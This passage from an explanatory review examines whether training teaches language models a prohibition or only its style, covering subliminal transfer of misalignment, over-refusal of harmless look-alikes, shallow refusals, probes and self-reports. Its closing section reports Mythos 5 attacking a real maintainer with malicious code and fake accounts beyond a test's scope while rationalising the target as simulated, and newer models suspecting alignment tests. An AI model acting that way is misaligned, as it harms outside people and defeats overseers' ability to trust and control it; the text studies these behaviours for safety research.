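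Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point of the two models. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the original model's. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the original model's scores on the number prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to

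$$\Delta^{\top}\!\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's parameters, and usually moves it closer. The same parameters also affect what the student writes about animals. If the two models have different origins, $\Delta$ no longer describes a small step from one to the other, and the argument fails. The argument also doesn't predict which traits will transfer or how strongly.

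Removing suspicious numbers would be difficult because the signal consists of small shifts in which number comes next. Amjith and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced most of the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly removed the effect.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is reliable. They link it to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. In one test, student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that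 favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 9%.

Later experiments contradict part of this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all its parameters. They also found that a shared base model isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random parameters and seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of less than one point. The strongest transfer between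 different small models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can also cross between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The researchers who ran the cheating experiment had argued that hidden traces could not fully explain the effect because it appeared in several models. That argument is weaker if such traces sometimes cross from one model to another.

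The student may also learn something cruder than the trait itself. Amjith and colleagues instructed some teachers to hate cats, and the students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers. They had learned the topic rather than the attitude. The attitude did matter for the color crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson chose it as their favorite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. Nobody has tested this with prohibitions, but a teacher instructed to avoid refund promises might pass on a tendency to bring up refunds.

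### Harmless replies from a misaligned teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a more realistic case than training on random numbers. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on one narrow kind of bad reply, such as harmful medical advice. The teachers then answered ordinary requests on many subjects, and a judge model removed every reply that fell below a strict standard of safety and coherence. The student, a copy of the teacher's original, well-behaved model, was trained on the remaining replies. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT.

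| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Student trained on filtered replies to ordinary requests | 57.6% |
| Student trained on the teacher's mathematics solutions | 25.6% |
| Teacher | 83.3% |

Some of the filtered replies may have contained slightly bad advice that the judge missed, so the 57.6% probably isn't all due to hidden traces. Mathematics solutions are much less likely to contain bad advice, so the rise from 6.7% to 25.6% is better evidence that a trait can pass through harmless text. Askin and colleagues used LoRA, so the doubts about that method apply here too. They also cite a study of realistic training in which removing every reward-hacking episode from the data did not remove the resulting misalignment.

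Good behavior can be passed on in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students on ordinary replies from a well-behaved teacher, the rate of misaligned answers fell almost to the original model's level, even though the replies were not about safety. In related experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored its tokens. Changing the text affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which kinds of requests it appeared on.

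The source of the good replies therefore matters to the retailer as well as their content. Replies by human clerks carry no traces of a related model. But suppose the retailer has its current assistant, which sometimes promises refunds, write thousands of new replies. Training a fresh copy of the same base model on the replies without a promise could still pass on the old assistant's behavior. Using replies from clerks, or from a model that already follows the rule under pressure, would be safer. Having another model reword the old assistant's replies may not remove the risk, because Askin and colleagues cite two studies in which traits survived paraphrasing.

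## Does the model represent the rule or the style of compliance?

Even with a good source of replies, the retailer can't tell from ordinary tickets whether its assistant has learned the refund rule or only the clerks' manner. A model represents the rule only if something inside it separates refund promises from other replies because they are promises, and that distinction affects what the model writes. The table lists four kinds of evidence for this.

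| Evidence | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes violations in new forms | Show it promises worded unlike any in the training data, or give it disguised tempting prompts | It may recognize a promise and still make one |
| It permits harmless look-alikes | Ask for replies that discuss refunds or approvals without promising anything | It may have no rule at all |
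| It can state the rule | Ask what it avoids, without the policy in the prompt | It may be guessing, or may not act on what it says |
| An internal signal for the violation influences its conduct | Look for the signal, then change it and see whether the replies change | The signal may track something that usually accompanies violations |

The first two tests are informative only when used together, because an assistant that refuses to discuss money can pass the first, and an assistant without any rule can pass the second.

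### What imitation copies

The worry that imitation teaches style more than substance comes partly from early attempts to copy ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and skill that the copied answers didn't cover, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, because they had picked up its confident style without its accuracy. Their output also became less toxic, so the style they copied included some of ChatGPT's restraint.

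In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, only 13 of which concerned safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

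Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argued against the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, saying that style stops improving after a few examples, while performance on mathematics and other reasoning tasks keeps improving with more. If the hypothesis were strictly true, fine-tuning could bring out prohibitions a model already understood but could not teach it the retailer's own.

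Refusals are often little more than a format. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They then trained a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a stock refusal, with a fluent sentence unrelated to the request, or with a safe answer specific to the request. Harmless requests kept their ordinary answers. The model learned the stock refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Within roughly 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests outside the training data.

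To do this, the model had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had learned something more general than a list of prompts. But this was knowledge of when to produce a certain sentence. The unrelated sentence worked just as well as the refusal, so the result gives no reason to think the model had learned anything about which outputs are forbidden.

### Violations in new forms

A model that decides whether to refuse by classifying the prompt can fail when a forbidden request sounds innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. One pair of prompts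 can't show how often this happens, but in this case the refusal depended on the wording of the request rather than the information it asked for.

Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training puts too much emphasis on when to refuse and too little on what makes an output unsafe. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each reply for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and used the reward

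$$r = h \times s$$

This training gives no reward for a severe violation, however useful the reply is, and little reward for a curt refusal. In a controlled comparison, it made replies safer than refusal training did when a request could serve either good or bad ends. Safety was about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. The model also learned from the low rewards its own unsafe replies received, so it was not trained on good outputs alone.

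Imitation can also teach a model to handle new forms, depending on what it imitates. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about written safety rules before answering. They often started its reasoning with a passage leading toward a harmful answer, so that the model had to correct itself. They kept the results that refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones, then fine-tuned the original model on them, with the rules removed from the prompts and the bad opening passages excluded from the loss. They then repeated the cycle, using the improved model to generate the data.

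The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated harmless, for openly harmful requests and for ones disguised in various ways. Unless stated otherwise, no version had the rules in its prompt during the test.

| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B: open | Disguised | Qwen3-14B: open | Disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 60.4% | 21.9% | 93.6% | 20.8% |
| Original model with rules in the prompt | 99.9% | 84.4% | 100% | 83.8% |
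| Reasoning step removed | 99.2% | 58.9% | 98.0% | 25.0% |
| SFT on reasoning about the rules | 99.9% | 81.1% | 100% | 87.4% |
| STAR-S | 99.9% | 93.6% | 100% | 94.2% |

The last four versions behave almost the same on openly harmful requests but differ on disguised ones. This is good evidence that a model trained only on permitted outputs can learn more than what a refusal looks like, at least when those outputs include reasoning. It fits the experiment in which training on plain good transcripts reduced Claude's misconduct from 22% to 15%, while training on transcripts written under an ethical instruction reduced it to about 3%.

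Reasoning about safety is not enough by itself, however. A model trained on another set of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning scored only 56.6% or 62.5% on the disguised requests. The models could also apply the rules fairly well before any training if the rules were in the prompt, so SFT may mostly have taught them to apply the rules without a reminder. Wu and colleagues also took their training requests from WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests, so the disguises in the tests may not have been entirely new to the models.

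### Harmless look-alikes

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to answer "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program, because it contains the word "kill".

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured how over-refusal develops during SFT. Three models learned from 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models came to respond safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The smallest model's probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% early in training.

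The explanation is the same overlap that made a near miss more likely when the model imitated a permitted reply, except that here the overlap is between prompts. If the model trains on a refusal *y* to a harmful request *x*, the change in the probability of refusing another request *x′* is roughly

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where *K* measures how similar the two requests are to the model. Suppose training raises the score for refusing harmful requests, relative to answering them, by 3. If the model refused them 20% of the time before, it now refuses them 83% of the time. For a look-alike with a similarity of 0.8, the score rises by 2.4, and refusals go from 5% to 37%. With a similarity of 0.2, they would reach only 9%. SFT left the similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes high throughout training, so it couldn't raise refusals of one without raising refusals of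 the other.

One remedy is to train on contrasting examples. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, introduced CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfill, along with harmless requests that resemble them, such as "How to break into the car detailing business?" The best form of supervised fine-tuning in the study improved refusals with relatively little over-refusal. Preference training on the harmless requests reduced over-refusal further.

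*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a training stage before the usual SFT on refusals. This stage uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless look-alikes, without replies. It trains the model's early and middle layers to represent requests similarly within each group and differently across the two groups. The table compares this method with plain SFT and with SFT that also includes look-alikes. Compliance is averaged over four sets of harmless look-alikes not used in training.

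| Model and measure | Plain SFT | SFT with look-alikes | Contrastive stage, then SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, compliance with look-alikes | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety on harmful requests | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with look-alikes | 72% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety on harmful requests | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, compliance with look-alikes | 82% | 82% | 92% |
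| Llama-3-8B, safety on harmful requests | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The contrastive stage made all three models more willing to answer look-alikes, with little or no loss of safety. However, it reduced factual knowledge somewhat, and for the two larger models, a judge model slightly preferred the plain SFT model's answers. Adding look-alikes to the SFT data had a much smaller effect, but this was a weak test of permitted examples because the look-alikes were a small addition to 21,000 other examples.

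### Contrasts can teach shortcuts too

Contrastive training is open to the same doubt as imitation. A contrastive loss rewards any difference that separates the two groups, whether or not the developer intended it. The harmful requests in the contrastive stage came from the HH-RLHF dataset, while experts wrote the look-alikes for a test of over-refusal, so a model could have separated the groups partly by style. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model also improved on other test sets. But the innocent requests in two of those sets, like the look-alikes, were written around alarming words, so the model may have learned to spot that pattern instead of learning what makes a request harmful.

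Preference training on replies has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual preference pairs for safety training take little account of context, so they can reinforce the same stock refusals as SFT does.

The near misses the retailer collects can also go wrong if they all differ from permitted replies in the same word. Suppose every rejected reply has "approve" where the preferred one has "decide". A model that merely avoids the word "approve" then gets the same loss as one that avoids promises. Two more kinds of reply would tell them apart:

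| | Contains "approve" | Doesn't contain "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | "Billing will approve your refund." | "You'll see the money back on your card by Friday." |
| Permitted | "Billing may approve your refund or turn it down." | "Billing will decide on your refund." |

The pairs in this example come only from the top left and the bottom right. A model that has learned to avoid the word will wrongly reject the permitted reply that contains it and miss the promise about Friday. The retailer could add such replies to the training data, but it should keep different ones for testing, because the model may also learn those particular exceptions.

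### Asking the model what it learned

Some of the best evidence that examples can teach more than style comes from models that describe the behavior they were trained to show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions. When they asked one such model how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". A model that had copied only the surface of its training examples would have no reason to name the behavior in them.

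A study by Plunkett and colleagues makes it less plausible that the model was making a lucky guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by weighing several attributes. The researchers generated the weights at random, so the models could not have learned them in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the models could report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

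The retailer needs a similar control, because an assistant that says "I can't promise refunds" may only be repeating what support staff at many companies say. A better test would train two copies of a model on replies that offer vouchers, with a maximum of 20 dollars for one copy and 35 for the other. The replies would never state the maximum, and each copy would then be asked for its limit. If each gave the right number, it would have learned from permitted examples a limit it could not have guessed.

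*Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls self-reports unreliable when a model hasn't been trained to describe itself, and trains models to do it better. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small change is enough to produce this ability. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect on behavior. But the ability was specific to each subject, so a model that can describe how it handles lotteries may be unable to describe how it handles refunds.

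A fixed vector pushes the model in the same direction on every prompt. This may be enough for a general tendency such as taking risks, but many prohibitions, like the airline's rule about who may receive a certificate, depend on circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that self-awareness gets worse when a behavior appears only in response to a particular trigger. A model may therefore have the most trouble reporting these conditional rules, which are the ones that most need explaining.

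A model can also describe its own tendency without knowing that anything is forbidden. "I avoid promising refunds" is accurate whether the model is following a rule or a habit. And a model can learn the words of a prohibition without obeying it, like the model that wrote "DO NOT USE" in its own insecure code.

### Recognition and refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look for a prohibition in a model's internal activity using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from this activity, such as whether a request is harmful. They often measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

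*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study three models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. Yet probes on their later layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97, about as well as before fine-tuning. The models still contained the information needed to recognize a violation, but it no longer led to refusals.

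Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version, so this doesn't mean that the models' original way of recognizing harm was intact. A high AUC may also depend on easy comparisons. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that internal features did not reliably separate harmful requests from look-alikes, even in recent models. In the retailer's case, a probe that separates refund promises from replies about opening hours might only be detecting that the topic is refunds. The probe should be tested on whether it can separate promises from permitted replies about the same refund.

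Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the gap more directly in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, finding one internal direction associated with how harmful a request is and another associated with refusing. Shifting a model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed how it judged a request, while shifting it along the refusal direction changed whether it refused, without a matching change in judgment. Interventions like these are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they test whether a signal influences what the model does. In a test with 30 requests, Tian and colleagues also found that weakening a model's internal tendency to refuse raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 10% to 63%.

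Training can thus make a model more or less likely to refuse without changing how well it recognizes harm. If a model already recognizes promises well from pretraining, training on the retailer's replies mainly has to connect that recognition to what the assistant writes. The tests with disguised requests show that this connection can hold for familiar wordings and fail for others.

Negative examples don't necessarily remove the forbidden behavior from the model either. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 after DPO had made it less toxic. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words had barely changed. Instead, DPO had made small changes elsewhere that kept the model from activating those parts, and the researchers could easily reverse the effect. GPT-2 is an old and small model, but the result is consistent with the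 experiment in which penalized passwords resurfaced.

The retailer's assistant can keep the ability to write a promise. It may have to quote one from a customer's earlier email, or explain to a new clerk why it was wrong. But the assistant needs to reliably avoid making promises when it shouldn't, and a small change that bypasses the ability without removing it may not be very reliable.

### Refusals that don't last past the opening

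One reason refusals fail may be that training mainly affects how a reply starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that, on harmful requests, they differed most in the first few tokens of the reply and much less after that. A model can get a low loss on stock refusals by learning mainly the opening, because even a model without safety training is likely to continue "I'm sorry, but I can't" as a refusal.

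A model can begin a reply with a refusal and then produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues gave 110 harmful requests to a model after harmful fine-tuning and grouped them by the probability that the model assigned to a refusing opening. In the group with probabilities above 90%, 22 of the 32 replies began as refusals and then turned harmful. Across all 110 requests, this happened 83 times. The fine-tuning had already damaged the model's safety training, so these figures don't estimate how often an intact model would do the same. But they show that a tester who checks only the first sentence of each reply could miss most of the violations.

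A support assistant can fail in the same way by writing "I can't promise anything, but the money will be on your card by Friday". The remedy is to train on complete replies and on recoveries from bad openings. Tian and colleagues trained the model on whole refusals while keeping its first-token probabilities close to those of the original model. Using both methods worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

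### Refusals under later training

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, usually on subjects unrelated to safety. If the model has learned only a narrow pattern, this later training may easily overwrite it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether safe answers tailored to each request would last longer than stock refusals. To produce the tailored answers, they had a model explain how and why each request was harmful. They trained models first on one kind of safe answer and then on harmless data. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to harmful requests after each stage, for three sets of safety data.

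| Safety data | Stock refusals | Dataset's own safe answers | Tailored answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SorryBench | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on tailored answers gave the fewest harmful replies in every row of the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how unusual stock refusals are for the original model. In the BeaverTails experiment, replies from the model trained on stock refusals had a perplexity of 38 when measured with the original model, compared with less than 4 for replies from the model trained on tailored answers. A phrase the original model would hardly ever have written may be easy to add and just as easy to displace.

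The advantage in durability is smaller than it looks because models trained on tailored answers were safer before the later training began. On Do Not Answer, that later training raised the share of harmful replies by 30 percentage points in models trained on tailored answers, 26 in those trained on stock refusals and 17 in those trained on the dataset's own answers. Most replies ended up harmful with every method. Tailored answers also differ from stock refusals in length, wording and attention to the request, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of the training updates don't separate the effects of these differences.

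Durability is also an imperfect sign that a model has learned a rule. The probes could still detect harmful requests in models that no longer refused them, so a model could in principle understand a prohibition well and still stop following it after later training. The retailer should therefore repeat its tests after every round of training, even if the new data is unrelated to refunds.

### An attack that the model judged harmful

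A recent case shows how far a very capable model's conduct can diverge from the rules it recognizes. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, the model instead submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

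Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated tools to recreate the situation just before the attack. They took a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

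After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, however, it attacked as often as before, and it attacked in every observed run even with all 16 additions. Attacks became rare only with a further section instructing it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore greatly changed what the model did, while the facts from which it should have inferred that the attack was wrong changed only its answers to questions.

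In its reasoning during the task, the model often claimed that the maintainer was simulated. One justification was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. This is a risk for methods that train models to reason about rules, because a model can also use reasoning to justify an exception.

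Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

They suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check this. The case therefore can't show whether more negative examples would have helped. It does show that the retailer can't rely on asking its assistant whether it may promise a refund. The retailer also has to observe the assistant late in a long conversation, when promising a refund would resolve the customer's complaint.

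Newer Anthropic models did much better in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models had become better at respecting limits or better at recognizing such tests. Among OpenAI's models, attempts to deliver malicious code rose with newer versions, from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.
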